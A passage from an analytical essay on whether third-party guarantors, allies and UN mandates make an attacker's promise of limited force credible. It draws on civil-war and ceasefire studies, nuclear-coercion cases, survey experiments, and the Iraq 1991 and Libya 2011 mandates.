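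Allies may bring bases, money or bombers, which make the threat stronger. Their effect on the promise to limit the attack depends on who can order another one. Suppose that each member of a coalition is 90 percent likely to respect the limit, that their decisions are independent, and that any of them can attack alone. The chance that they all respect it is 90 percent with one member, 73 percent with three and 59 percent with five. If another attack instead needed the consent of all members of a three-member coalition, the chance of one would be 1 in 1,000. Real allies react to the same events, so their decisions wouldn't be independent and the contrast would be smaller. Still, adding an ally whose consent the attacker needs can make the promise more believable, while adding one that can attack alone makes it less believable.

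Partners may also weaken the threat. Wolford (2014), in *Showing Restraint, Signaling Resolve*, models a coalition leader that wants to convince a target it will fight, but whose partner will stay only if the war isn't too costly. To keep the partner, the leader may prepare a bombing campaign instead of an invasion. The effect depends on the target's strength, as Wolford explains in a summary, *Weak Threats Outweigh Strong Allies*. A weaker target may mistake the modest preparations for a bluff and refuse to give in, leading to a war the leader could have avoided by acting alone. Against a stronger target, the need to keep the partner discourages the leader from bluffing, which makes war less likely.

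Wolford considers a target that doubts the leader will fight. The preparations that affect this doubt also affect whether the target of a limited strike believes the attacker will stop. A government that fears being overthrown would be relieved to see bombers without an invasion force, though the bombers might not persuade it to meet the attacker's demands.

### What managing spoilers requires

Pauly's "managing spoilers" means showing the target that the attacker alone will decide whether the punishment continues. The attacker can keep a spoiler out of the negotiations, pay it to cooperate or take away its ability to act. During the talks with Libya that ended in 2003, the United States and Britain shut out officials and others who might have wrecked the deal. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Obama administration helped shape a law that limited Congress's ability to interfere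 with lifting sanctions. In 2017, by contrast, Congress restricted the president's power to lift some sanctions on Russia.

These efforts can also be evidence of good faith. An attacker that secretly has wider aims has little reason to use money or political influence to restrain an ally that would pursue those aims for it. A target can therefore learn more from seeing the attacker withhold bombs from a more ambitious ally than from another statement that the attacker's aims are limited.

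Restraining a spoiler during negotiations may be enough to get a deal, because a deal is easier to block than to undo. But a government that signed the deal can still undo it, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018, after a new president had taken office.

How to manage a spoiler also depends on what it wants. Stephen Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* studied spoilers of the 1990s, meaning leaders and groups that used violence to wreck peace agreements. GSDRC's summary, *Spoiler problems in peace processes*, lists three types. Limited spoilers have a restricted goal, such as a share of power. Greedy spoilers demand more when they would lose little by it and less when they would lose a lot. Total spoilers want complete power and won't change their minds. Outsiders tried giving spoilers what they wanted, teaching them to accept common rules,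 and punishing them.

This suggests that an attacker could restrain an ally with greedy aims by threatening to cut off its weapons, because such an ally scales back its aims when pursuing them becomes more harmful to it. If the ally is determined to topple the target's government, the attacker would have to make the ally unable to do so. The United States would have to choose between these approaches if it promised Iran that Israel would stop. A change of leader may also change a spoiler's type, but only if the leader, and not the followers, was the source of the trouble.

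Even without a spoiler, the attacker can undermine its own promise by making several demands and threatening the same punishment for all of them. A target that gives up its weapons program gains little if the attacker will bomb it anyway over its missiles or its treatment of protesters. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that meeting one demand brings some relief. A mandate for force might help if it specified a single demand and ended the authority to use force once the target met it, but the attacker would still have to be willing to stay within the mandate.

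### When a guarantee makes the target bolder

A guarantee may also change what the target does. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss, as when insured drivers become less careful. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson applies the idea to a state that provokes an enemy because a stronger state has promised to defend it. A target with a guarantee against further strikes might similarly retaliate harder or rebuild its weapons program sooner.

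Defenders have worded their commitments in different ways to deal with this. Benson counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to a member. In 74 of them, the allies promised help whatever happened. Another 139 promised it only if a state outside the alliance started the conflict, and 46 left open whether anyone would have to fight.

The US treaty with Taiwan in 1954 shows why a defender might choose to be vague. Communist China was shelling Quemoy, a small island just off its coast that Taiwan's Nationalist government held. The United States promised to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but the treaty referred to other islands only as "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". The Eisenhower administration feared that a firm promise would let the Nationalists draw it into a war on the mainland. A promise to help only if the Communists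 attacked first would have been hard to apply, since both sides used the islands for raids and outsiders often couldn't tell who had started a clash.

Schelling thought that visible loopholes like this one weakened a threat. Benson replies that this view leaves out the ally's behavior. If there is an even chance that the defender will stay out, the enemy may still decide that an attack is too risky, while the ally has to consider that it might fight alone. Ambiguity works if it deters both of them. If the enemy is more willing to gamble than the ally, it may attack despite the risk.

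Moral hazard can sometimes prevent a war. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, treat an alliance as an insurance policy that pays out if a member fights. In their model, a challenger decides whether to threaten a member, which then either gives in or fights. The promise of aid makes the member more willing to fight, and a challenger that expects this may not make the threat.

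Another hypothetical example in their framework shows that the amount of aid matters. A challenger demands half of a prize. It has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost it 60 percent of the prize's value. It doesn't know what a war would cost the other state, but thinks any amount from nothing to half of the prize's value is equally likely.

| Aid promised in a war, as a share of the prize | Chance that the state would fight | Challenger's expected gain from a threat | Chance of war |
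|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 36% of the prize | 20% |
| 20% | 60% | 8% of the prize | 60% |
| 30% | 80% | A loss of 6% | None, because there is no threat |

In this example, a moderate promise triples the risk of war, while a slightly larger one removes it. The result depends on the challenger expecting the aid to arrive, and Benson and colleagues deliberately leave out doubts about whether allies keep their word. The protected state in their model only responds to threats, so it can't start a crisis by provoking the challenger.

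A guarantor could try to discourage provocation by promising protection only if the target held its fire and did not rebuild its program. Someone would have to decide whether a new tunnel was a weapons site, or whether a militia's rocket counted as the target's retaliation. An attacker looking for a reason to resume would have an incentive to say the target had broken the terms, and a guarantor that didn't want to act would have an incentive to agree.

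### Who guarantees the guarantor

A guarantor's promise has its own commitment problem. Adding a second guarantor to back the first one's promise may help, but the target then depends on both.

The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The credibility test* argues that European governments need guarantees from the United States before they can give any to Ukraine, because European forces are unlikely to deter Russia seriously without American or at least NATO backing. It also describes President Trump as too unpredictable to rely on. Suppose that the Europeans were 80 percent likely to act with American support and 10 percent likely without it. If the chance of American support were 50 percent, they would be 45 percent likely to act overall. If it fell to 20 percent, that likelihood would fall to 24 percent, even though nothing had changed in Europe.

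The first guarantor needs less backing if it has its own reasons to act and has already prepared to do so. NATO is an example. Article 5 lets each member decide what action it "deems necessary", so the text commits them to fairly little. According to a participant in the discussion summarized in Brookings' *Security guarantees for Ukraine*, the commitment is strong mainly because of decades of joint planning, exercises and shared command. An attacker can see these preparations, and they would make it harder for a guarantor to stand aside.

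A guarantor can also become the attacker, as the Razumkov Centre warns. Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Having several guarantors didn't solve the problem, because the United States and Britain were unwilling to fight Russia.

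Even a reliable guarantor may set an end date. In February 2026, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the United States had proposed 15-year guarantees, but that he and investors needed at least 20 years. Walter found that outside troops did not help a settlement if they planned to leave by a fixed date, because the fighting resumed soon after they left.

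## What statistical studies and survey experiments have found

Walter tested her theory of guarantors on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. In six of them, an outside power promised to protect the two sides while they carried out a peace agreement. All six ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years, compared with only two of the other 35.

That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of guarantees, because in 24 of the 35 wars without one, the two sides never held serious talks and there was nothing to guarantee. Among the 17 wars that reached serious talks, all six with a guarantee were settled, compared with two of the eleven without one. The numbers are tiny, but luck is a poor explanation. If guarantees had nothing to do with success, all six would fall among the eight settled wars by chance only about once in 440 tries.

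A bigger worry is how Walter sorted the cases. She called a guarantee weak if it was only a public promise by the guarantor's leader or envoy, moderate if it came with at least 500 soldiers, and strong if it came with at least 10,000. Both strong guarantees were in Lebanon, where the United States sent about 14,000 troops in 1958 and Syria sent 30,000 in 1976. Walter explains in a footnote that she counted forces of this size as a guarantee if they brought peace, so her definition of a guarantee depends partly on the outcome it is meant to explain. She also counts the 1976 settlement as a success, although most histories date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990. All four guarantees outside Lebanon succeeded.

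Walter's finding that outside troops don't help if they plan to leave rests on Laos and Vietnam, but she counts neither country as having had a guarantee. Counting both as failed guarantees would give six successes out of eight, or 75 percent instead of 100 percent. That is still a good record, but the difference would matter a lot to a rebel leader deciding whether to disarm.

Walter noticed a pattern among the six successes that may be the most useful one for a state facing limited strikes. The weakest guarantee, Haile Selassie's promise to the Sudanese rebels, came with some of the most detailed protections inside the country. The south got its own regional government, and southerners were to make up half of the army's southern command. Lebanon's two agreements gave the fighters much less protection, but a large foreign army backed each one. Six cases can't establish a rule, but these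 fit the idea that a party which can still defend itself needs less outside help.

In Walter's data, settlement was much more closely associated with guarantees than with mediation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, guarantees scored 0.84, a military stalemate 0.38 and the presence of a mediator 0.26, which was too weak to rule out chance. Only half of the successful agreements had a mediator. Walter suspects that mediators get credit for guarantees that their governments supply. She thinks Britain's willingness to send troops to Rhodesia mattered more than the skill of Lord Carrington, who chaired the talks.

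### Ceasefires between states

Ceasefires between states resemble the end of a limited strike more than civil-war settlements do, because both sides keep their armies. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna studied how long peace lasted after ceasefires between states from 1946 to 1997. Peace lasted longer where the agreement provided for demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, joint commissions to settle disputes, or an explicit third-party guarantee.

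Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen (2005) found in *Making and Keeping Peace* that ceasefires were more likely to collapse when third parties had pushed the two sides into them. They argue that each side learns from fighting how a longer war would go. If an outsider stops a war early, one side may still believe it could win more and will be tempted to try again once the pressure eases. Kyle Beardsley (2008) describes a similar pattern in *Agreement without Peace?*, where mediation made peace more likely soon after a crisis but more fragile in the long run.

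These findings are compatible if how long a third party stays involved matters more than whether it is present on the day of the ceasefire. A guarantor or a peacekeeping force can still be there a year later, while a president who telephones both capitals and demands a halt may have turned to other matters. A short-lived ceasefire can be enough for a target that only has to decide whether to fire back this week, but it is much less useful to one deciding whether to give up its weapons program.

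There is also some evidence that allies can hold a state back. Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds (2014) argue in *To Concede or to Resist?* that a state which values its alliance may settle a crisis it would otherwise have fought over, because it fears losing its ally's help. Their statistical results support the view that defensive alliances often promote peace in this way as well as by discouraging attacks. But their evidence covers only states facing a demand, not the attacker. An attacker that depends on a patron for ammunition has a similar reason to listen, though it is also the side that is winning.

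### How third parties choose their cases

Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, examined why outside powers give guarantees, using new data on civil conflicts from 1989 to 2014, a case study of the Second Congo War and interviews. A potential guarantor was more likely to step in when it thought the two sides preferred a settlement to more fighting. Its own interests also mattered, and its capacity shaped the kind of guarantee it gave.

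If guarantors prefer conflicts that are already close to peace, guarantees will look more effective than they are. Mediators may instead choose the worst conflicts, which would make mediation look less effective than it is. A hypothetical example shows how large these errors can be. Suppose there are 100 wars. Without outside involvement, 50 easy wars each have an 80 percent chance of settlement, and 50 hard wars each have a 20 percent chance. Outsiders get involved in 50 of the 100 wars.

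| Who gets involved | Wars they choose | True effect | Settled with them | Settled without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious guarantors | 40 easy, 10 hard | None | 68% | 32% |
| Mediators who seek out the worst wars | 10 easy, 40 hard | Adds 20 percentage points | 52% | 68% |

The guarantors do nothing to bring about peace but seem to double its chances. The mediators seem to do harm, even though they help in every war they enter.

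Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing wars that were equally hard to settle. Walter attempted a regression, a method for weighing several causes at once, and the results were broadly consistent with her other findings. But the method requires some guaranteed settlements that failed, and her data had none. Regression also can't adjust for anything the researcher didn't record, such as a private hint from one side that it was ready to stop.

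This bias matters less to a target than to a scholar, because the target only wants to know whether peace is likely, not whether the guarantee caused it. In the example, a war with a cautious guarantor has a 68 percent chance of settlement, compared with 50 percent for an average war, so the guarantor's willingness to get involved is evidence that settlement is more likely, even though its guarantee changes nothing. This is true only if the guarantor is free to refuse. If diplomats respond to the statistics by persuading guarantors to take on hard wars, a guarantee will no longer be evidence that the target's own case is an easy one.

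Later cases also broke the perfect record. Dwyer compares Angola and Mozambique, where the warring parties reached comprehensive agreements in 1991 and 1992 respectively. The UN promised to monitor and verify demobilization in both countries. Mozambique had peace for about 20 years, while Angola went back to war. Walter quotes a 1993 report that Angola's UNITA rebels were refusing to start demobilizing until a UN force of 12,000 was in place.

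Dwyer's definition of a guarantee covers monitoring, practical help with disarmament, and enforcement by troops. Only enforcement is close to what most people would mean by the word. When the government of Guinea-Bissau made peace with a military junta in 1998, a group of West African states promised a force to enforce the agreement. In Guatemala in 1996, the UN promised to monitor a ceasefire and to support and verify the rebels' disarmament. An average across both kinds of guarantee would be weak evidence of whether a guarantor will fight, or even cut off supplies, when someone breaks a promise.

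### Twenty-one attempts at nuclear coercion

Pauly's figures cover governments threatened over their nuclear programs, and these governments are more like the targets of limited strikes. He counts 21 attempts to stop or limit such programs by threatening force or economic punishment. The target conceded something in 15 of them (71 percent), compared with an average of about 35 percent for coercion in other fields.

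Pauly counts concessions generously. Closing a facility, cancelling a purchase, handing over equipment or letting inspectors in would all qualify, and a concession didn't have to last. By his dates, four of the 15 ended within a decade: one by Taiwan (1976–81), one by North Korea (1994–2003) and two by Iran (2003–5 and 2015–18). South Africa made another in 1977 but later built a nuclear arsenal. If those five count as failures, the success rate falls to 48 percent.

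States may also have avoided threatening the governments that were least likely to give in. To allow for this, Pauly adds five cases as failures. Other states considered confronting the Soviet Union, France, China and India over their programs but decided against it, and Israel attacked Syria's program in 2007 without first making a demand. The success rate stays above 50 percent. Pauly doesn't offer any of these rates as evidence for his theory of assurance, and uses the list to choose cases for closer study.

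The rates would be weak evidence for it in any case, because they measure what the target did, not what the attacker did next. Pauly lists Libya, Iran and Ukraine, and by some accounts Iraq, as states that received coercive assurances that others later broke, yet all four are counted as successes. An official in a target state who reviewed the 15 governments that gave way would find that three or four had reason to regret it.

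Several of the other successes have little to do with promises between enemies. West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea made four of the concessions under pressure from the United States, their protector. They could fear that it would abandon them, but had no serious reason to fear that it would bomb them after they complied.

Broken promises may also be rarer in such a list than they would be if targets were more trusting. As Pauly points out, targets won't concede to an attacker they don't believe, so it never gets the chance to break its word. The list also doesn't show what a third party adds, because Pauly didn't sort the attempts by whether anyone guaranteed the attacker's promise.

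### An experiment on threats and promises

A survey experiment avoids selection bias because the researcher randomly assigns what each person reads. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues gave 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025 and asked them to respond as policy advisers. In the story, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Experts in the story expect China to harass US forces in the area if Washington refuses.

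The researchers varied two details. Some people read that China had the stronger military in the region, and others read that the United States did. Everyone also read about an earlier deal in which China and Vietnam had divided another group of islands. In one version China had kept to the deal for five years, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how likely China was to carry out its threat if refused and how likely it was to leave US forces alone if it got the islands. A rating of 2 meant "as likely as not".

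| What respondents read | Belief in the threat | Belief in the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is stronger | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| China is stronger | 2.18 | 1.81 |
| China pressed Vietnam for more | 1.99 | 1.72 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | 1.98 | 2.06 |

As the theory of assurance predicts, greater power made the threat more believable and the promise less so. A record of restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. But the shift in belief was modest. Even when China had behaved well for five years, the average respondent gave only about even odds that it would keep its promise.

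Respondents were less willing to resist a strong China than a weak one, because power increased the credibility of the threat about twice as much as it reduced the credibility of the promise. This result doesn't fit easily with the view that America's strength explains its failures at coercion. Cebul and colleagues reply that their respondents were unsure about the threat at first, so power could make it more credible. If everyone already believed a state's threats, more power could do little except make its promises less credible. That may well describe the United States, but the experiment didn't test it.

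The scenario also posed little danger to the respondents' own country. They were citizens of a superpower, the islands were disputed by other countries, and the threat was harassment at sea. A government that has just lost its air defenses has far more to fear from a false promise. Officials may reason differently from the public. Cebul and colleagues repeated the analysis on the respondents who most resembled policymakers and found similar results, but these were still members of the public answering an online survey.

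No third party vouched for China in the story Cebul and colleagues gave respondents, and they leave alliances and international institutions to future research. The closest thing to a third-party guarantee in the experiment is the deal with Vietnam, since respondents judged China by how it had treated another country. A third party might help an attacker with a good record by making that record better known.

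### Who listens to the Security Council

Most experiments on third-party approval survey people who are in no danger of attack. Chu's *Social Cues* (2025) describes one that Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda (2015) ran in Japan about a US military action. One group read that the Security Council had approved the action unanimously. A second read that the Council had approved it with Russia and China abstaining and four elected members voting no. A third read that Russia and China had vetoed it, and a fourth read that the United States had not sought approval because it expected opposition.

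Tago and Ikeda use "A for effort" to describe the credit the United States got for asking the UN Security Council for approval. Support was lowest when it hadn't asked. Support was higher in the other three groups, with no clear difference between them, even between a veto and a unanimous yes.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval reassures bystanders by showing that the attacker has accepted limits. An attacker that loses the vote and attacks anyway has accepted no limit except some delay. Respondents may have taken the request itself as a sign of good intentions. Chu suggests instead that the Japanese public was following fellow democracies such as Britain and France and didn't care what Russia and China thought. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary the request to the Council separately from the support of other democracies.

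In an earlier American experiment with a similar difficulty, Joseph Grieco and colleagues (2011) found that approval by both NATO and the Security Council raised support for a war by about 24 to 27 percentage points, but they always varied the two together. Chu varied them separately. His respondents read a news story about a civil war in which armed groups were killing civilians, along with the positions of NATO and the Council on a US intervention.

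In a survey of 1,000 Americans, NATO's approval alone raised support for using force by 26 points compared with a case where both NATO and the UN Security Council were opposed. Adding the Council's approval raised support by another 4 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. A smaller survey of 408 people included a version in which the Council approved and NATO didn't. Averaged across the versions, NATO's approval raised support by about 16 points and the Council's by about 6. The version with only the Council's approval is odd because NATO members hold three of the Council's five vetoes, and respondents may have wondered how it could happen.

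Chu ran two more surveys in Japan, which isn't a NATO member, and got much the same result. NATO's approval alone raised support for an American intervention by about 16 points, and the Council's alone raised it by about 7. In Egypt, where he surveyed 1,839 people, neither body's approval had a clear effect, but the Arab League's approval raised support by almost 6 points.

Chu concludes that people take social cues from their own group about what is proper and what will earn respect. Americans and Japanese see NATO as the club of democracies, and Egyptians see the Arab League as their club, but no public sees the Security Council that way. Thompson and others developed a rival account, in which approval gives people information about the war. On that account, the Council's approval should count for more than NATO's because the Council's members are more varied.

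The surveys do seem to count against that version. If approval worked as a shortcut for people who knew little about foreign affairs, it should have mattered less to the well informed, but NATO's approval had at least as large an effect on them. It also had a larger effect on people who associated NATO with democracy and friends than on people who associated it only with military strength. NATO's approval still raised support after Chu removed its influence on what people expected the war to cost and achieve.

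But another informational account predicts much of what Chu found. In the Kydd model that opened the discussion of mediators, a listener believes an adviser who shares its interests. Americans who trust NATO and Egyptians who trust the Arab League could be doing the same. Chu acknowledges that this idea comes closest to his own, but argues that people respond to the cue itself, through pressure to conform and concern for their country's standing, even when they learn nothing about the war. His evidence on expected costs supports this argument. It is less decisive on whether people learn about the attacker's honesty, because a person could trust NATO's judgment of American intentions without having any view of what the war would cost.

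The surveys also concern humanitarian wars, where Chu thinks social considerations may matter most. He expects these considerations to matter less when a country's own security is at stake, as it usually is when one state bombs another's weapons program.

Thompson's theory was partly about foreign leaders, but there is less evidence about them. In 2023, Chu had YouGov ask 103 members of the British parliament whether they would rather have NATO's approval for a humanitarian intervention without the Security Council's, or the Council's without NATO's. Forty-seven percent chose NATO's, 21 percent chose the Council's, and the rest didn't know. Everyone answered the same question, so the poll shows a preference but not its cause.

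Whichever view in this debate is correct, a government under attack has most reason to listen to another government or an organization on its own side. No survey has tested this on people whose country was under attack.

### What nobody has measured

The table sets out how far each kind of evidence is from the question of whether a target believes a third party.

| Evidence | Whose response it records | Was a third party involved? | Did researchers measure belief in a promise of restraint? |
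|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-war settlements | Governments and rebels | In some cases | No, only whether peace lasted |
| Ceasefires between states | Governments | In some cases | No, only how long peace lasted |
| Nuclear coercion | Governments under threat | Not part of the count | Only in case studies of four countries |
| Experiment on a Chinese threat | The American public | No | Yes |
| Surveys on UN and NATO approval | Publics abroad and in the attacking state, and British politicians | Yes | No, only support for the war |

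How long peace lasts is a poor measure of whether the target believed the guarantee. A ceasefire can last because the target trusted the guarantor or because the target had run out of missiles. A target can also believe the guarantee and still fire back, to satisfy its own public or to discourage another attack.

An experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers might tell people that a foreign air force has just bombed a weapons site in their country and says it is finished. They could vary who confirms this: nobody, a neutral government, a friend of the respondents' own country, or the attacker's main arms supplier. Some respondents could also read that the supplier had held back a shipment of bombs. It would be useful to ask people how likely they thought another attack was, separately from whether they wanted revenge.

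Such a survey would be most informative in states with contested weapons programs, but it would also be hardest to run there. People may not feel free to tell a pollster that they trust an enemy's promise. Researchers also can't survey the officials who would make the decision, and those officials would have private messages and intelligence that no survey can reproduce.

Researchers can sometimes learn afterwards what such officials thought. Pauly used the captured Iraqi recordings and, for Libya, the accounts of American and British negotiators, who speak more freely now that Qaddafi's government is gone. These sources are much better evidence of belief than any count of ceasefires, but they come disproportionately from governments that fell. Leaders who were right to trust a promise are more likely to have died in office with their files still closed.

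## Cases of UN authorization: Iraq 1991 and Libya 2011

The Security Council authorized force in both the Gulf War and the 2011 intervention in Libya, and neither mandate mentioned overthrowing the government. President George H. W. Bush ended the Gulf War on 28 February 1991, with American troops about 150 miles from Baghdad and Saddam Hussein still in power. In Libya, NATO aircraft stayed until rebels had taken the capital and killed Muammar Qaddafi.

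### What a mandate limits on paper

A mandate can name a purpose, rule out certain means, set an end date and require reports. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 678 (1990)* gave it until 15 January 1991 to leave. After that, states working with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to enforce the Council's demands. The Council adopted the resolution by 12 votes to 2, with China abstaining. It adopted Resolution 1973, on Libya, in March 2011 by 10 votes to none, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011). Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

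| | Resolution 678 (Iraq) | Resolution 1973 (Libya) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the force | To get Iraq out of Kuwait and "restore international peace and security in the area" | To protect civilians under threat of attack, partly by enforcing a no-fly zone |
| Means ruled out | None | A foreign occupation force |
| End date | None | None |
| Reports | Regular reports to the Council | Immediate notice to the Secretary-General |

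The Libya resolution looks tighter than resolution 678 on Iraq because it barred an occupation. Resolution 678 contained no prohibitions, and its phrase "peace and security in the area" could cover almost any aim. For example, a government could argue that the Gulf would have no peace while Saddam ruled Iraq.

The Council had used the same phrase in June 1950, when it recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the North's invasion. By October the North's army was retreating, and the United States wanted to pursue it across the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between North and South. The Soviet Union had boycotted the Council in June but had since returned and could veto a new resolution, so the United States and its allies went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 7 October the Assembly voted 47 to 5 to recommend steps to ensure "conditions of stability throughout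 Korea" and elections for a single Korean government. In little more than three months, the UN's aim had grown from repelling an invasion to uniting the country. The Assembly could only recommend this, but a recommendation was enough for states that already had armies in Korea.

### Who can enforce the limits

A permanent member can veto any resolution that would widen a mandate the Council has granted. But narrowing or ending an open-ended mandate also takes a new resolution, which a permanent member fighting under the mandate can veto. International lawyers call this the reverse veto. In May 2011, for example, Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed a resolution to stop the bombing of Libya even if the other fourteen Council members had supported it. The Council ended the authorization unanimously in late October, a week after Qaddafi's death.

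If an authorization has an end date, a permanent member can use its veto to block renewal. Had resolution 1973 lapsed after 60 days, the attackers would have needed nine votes to continue, and Russia or China could have vetoed the renewal. Resolution 2231, on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, used a similar device to let a single permanent member bring sanctions back. However, a target may try to hold out until the end date, and an attacker that expects to lose the renewal vote may prefer to fight without a mandate, as NATO did over Kosovo in 1999.

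Reporting requirements are even weaker. Neither resolution set a penalty for late or misleading reports or gave anyone the power to halt operations on the basis of a report.

### What governments thought resolution 678 allowed

Many governments feared American ambitions in 1990 almost as much as Iraqi ones. Thompson recounts that King Fahd of Saudi Arabia suspected the Americans of wanting permanent bases, and that Arab governments would not accept a war to topple Saddam. The French hoped to keep their trade with Iraq. A Soviet foreign ministry official complained in August that nothing guaranteed the Americans would leave Saudi Arabia after the crisis. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, asked Bush for an assurance about this when they met in September.

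These governments had leverage because, by November, every Arab and European member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made the Council's approval a condition of supporting an attack, as had Canada and the Soviet Union. The Council had already shown in August that it could word an authorization tightly. After it placed a trade embargo on Iraq, American and British warships were ready to enforce it but let ships through for weeks while the Soviets considered a resolution. The United States wanted to permit "minimum use of force", which could have meant nearly anything. China, France and the Soviet Union insisted instead on measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances".

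They accepted weaker limits on the war itself. The Soviets asked for a deadline of 31 January and got 15 January, along with more moderate language. But the phrase "all necessary means" let the attackers choose their methods, and the resolution did not ban invading Iraq or replacing its government. The common understanding that the war was about Kuwait rested mostly on the Americans' stated aims. Egypt's foreign minister accepted this understanding, saying a day after the war began that it "does not have the purpose of destroying Iraq but of liberating Kuwait".

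Declassified records show that the Americans' public account of their aims was largely honest. The White House's *National Security Directive 54* (1991), Bush's top-secret order for the war, listed four purposes: to get Iraq out of Kuwait, restore Kuwait's government, protect American lives, and promote the security and stability of the Gulf. Three days later, Bush's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991) gave Congress much the same list and presented the aims as UN goals.

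It would also have shown how extensive a war for limited aims could be. Bush ordered his forces to destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities, eliminate the Republican Guard as a fighting force, and weaken popular support for the government. The fighting would end only when he himself decided that its purposes had been met. Under his orders, replacing Iraq's leaders would become an explicit aim if Iraq used chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition, or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields.

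Iraq then set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and Bush still didn't march on Baghdad. Even a stolen copy of the war plan would therefore have misled Saddam, by leading him to expect a harsher response than he got. Bush had warned Iraq in January against both destroying the oil wells and using chemical weapons. Iraq burned the wells but didn't use the weapons, so it is hard to know how much Saddam believed of the threat or of the promise that went with it.

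Under the directive, American officials were also to discourage Israel, a potential spoiler, from joining the war even if Iraq attacked it. The United States would instead respond with force on Israel's behalf. Iraqi missiles hit Israeli cities, but Israel stayed out of the war.

### Why the coalition didn't go to Baghdad

Bush and his advisers decided at a White House meeting on 27 February to stop the fighting. In HuffPost's *Desert Storm Turns Twenty*, the historian Geoffrey Wawro writes that they wrongly believed the bombing had destroyed Iraq's unconventional weapons, and that the coalition was losing the will to continue.

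Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, gave their reasons for not invading Iraq to remove Saddam in a 1998 essay for *Time*, reproduced in The Memory Hole's *Reasons Not to Invade Iraq, By George Bush Sr* (2003). They doubted that they could catch him, since American troops had struggled to find Manuel Noriega in Panama, a country they knew far better. They would also have had to occupy Baghdad and govern Iraq, and they feared that the country would break up and upset the balance of power in the Gulf. Like many of their Arab allies, they expected defeat to bring Saddam down without an invasion. They also wrote that the Arab partners would have deserted the coalition, and that exceeding the UN mandate would have ruined the precedent they hoped to set.

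Most of these reasons for not taking Baghdad would have applied without a mandate. If Bush thought that taking the city would leave the United States worse off, even a very weak guarantee would have seemed to work. Thompson makes a stronger case that the mandate constrained him. He notes that removing Saddam was among the options discussed early in the crisis, and that seeking the Council's support meant dropping it. He adds that Colin Powell and George W. Bush both later confirmed that the elder Bush had felt constrained by the resolutions. Thompson also acknowledges the other motives. A president who stops for practical reasons has a strong incentive to say afterwards that he was respecting the law, particularly when critics ask why he left a dictator in place.

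The Arab partners' influence is easier to see in a smaller decision. Bush and Scowcroft considered making Saddam come in person to Safwan, near the Kuwaiti border, to accept the terms of defeat. This would not have required an occupation. But if he had refused, they would have had to back down or resume the war. They thought resuming it would split the Arabs from the coalition, so they let him send a general instead.

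The partners could make such a split damaging to the United States. Nine Arab states sent personnel, including Egypt and Syria, and the campaign needed Saudi bases. According to Thompson's figures, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates paid about $37 billion of the roughly $54 billion that other governments contributed to the United States. Many Arab leaders would have welcomed Saddam's fall but opposed an American army in Baghdad, so their support was a better guarantee against occupation than against a coup.

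Resolution 678, whose wording had supposedly kept George H. W. Bush from going to Baghdad in 1991, was still in force when his son invaded Iraq in 2003. Britain and the United States cited it as part of their legal authority, arguing that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire and so revived the permission to use force. Most Arab governments opposed the war, but Kuwait let the invasion start from its territory. A lot had changed since 1991, including the attacks of September 2001, but the use of the same resolution to justify going to Baghdad suggests that its wording did little to limit the earlier war. The Arab partners mattered more, and the Americans' own reluctance probably mattered most.

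Even the limit of 1991 had gaps. In April, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* welcomed Kuwait's restoration and affirmed the territorial integrity of both Kuwait and Iraq. But it also required Iraq to give up its unconventional weapons and longer-range missiles permanently, which went well beyond freeing Kuwait. The ban on Iraqi oil exports would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied, so the United States or Britain could keep the ban in place by vetoing that decision, a "reverse veto". Bush said in May that he didn't want sanctions lifted while Saddam was in power. Saddam later concluded that no inspection report would free him of the sanctions, which was a reasonable reading of the voting rules. American troops also stayed in Saudi Arabia until 2003.

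### The promise to Libya

Britain was central to the 2003 deal in which Libya agreed to give up its weapons programs. Qaddafi's officials approached British intelligence that March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, and then held nine months of secret talks with the British and Americans. When Libya announced its decision in December, President George W. Bush said that leaders who gave up such programs would find "an open path to better relations". Prime Minister Tony Blair visited Qaddafi the following March. No outside state guaranteed the deal. Britain had helped to broker it, but Libya was also relying on Britain's own restraint, along with that of the United States.

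Britain kept its side of the understanding until a few weeks before it started bombing Libya. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* records William Hague, foreign secretary in 2011, saying that the policy of reconciliation had changed only in late February of that year. He had met Libya's foreign minister at the UN the previous September. If Hague is right, the promise was sincere for more than seven years, and the uprising against Qaddafi ended it.

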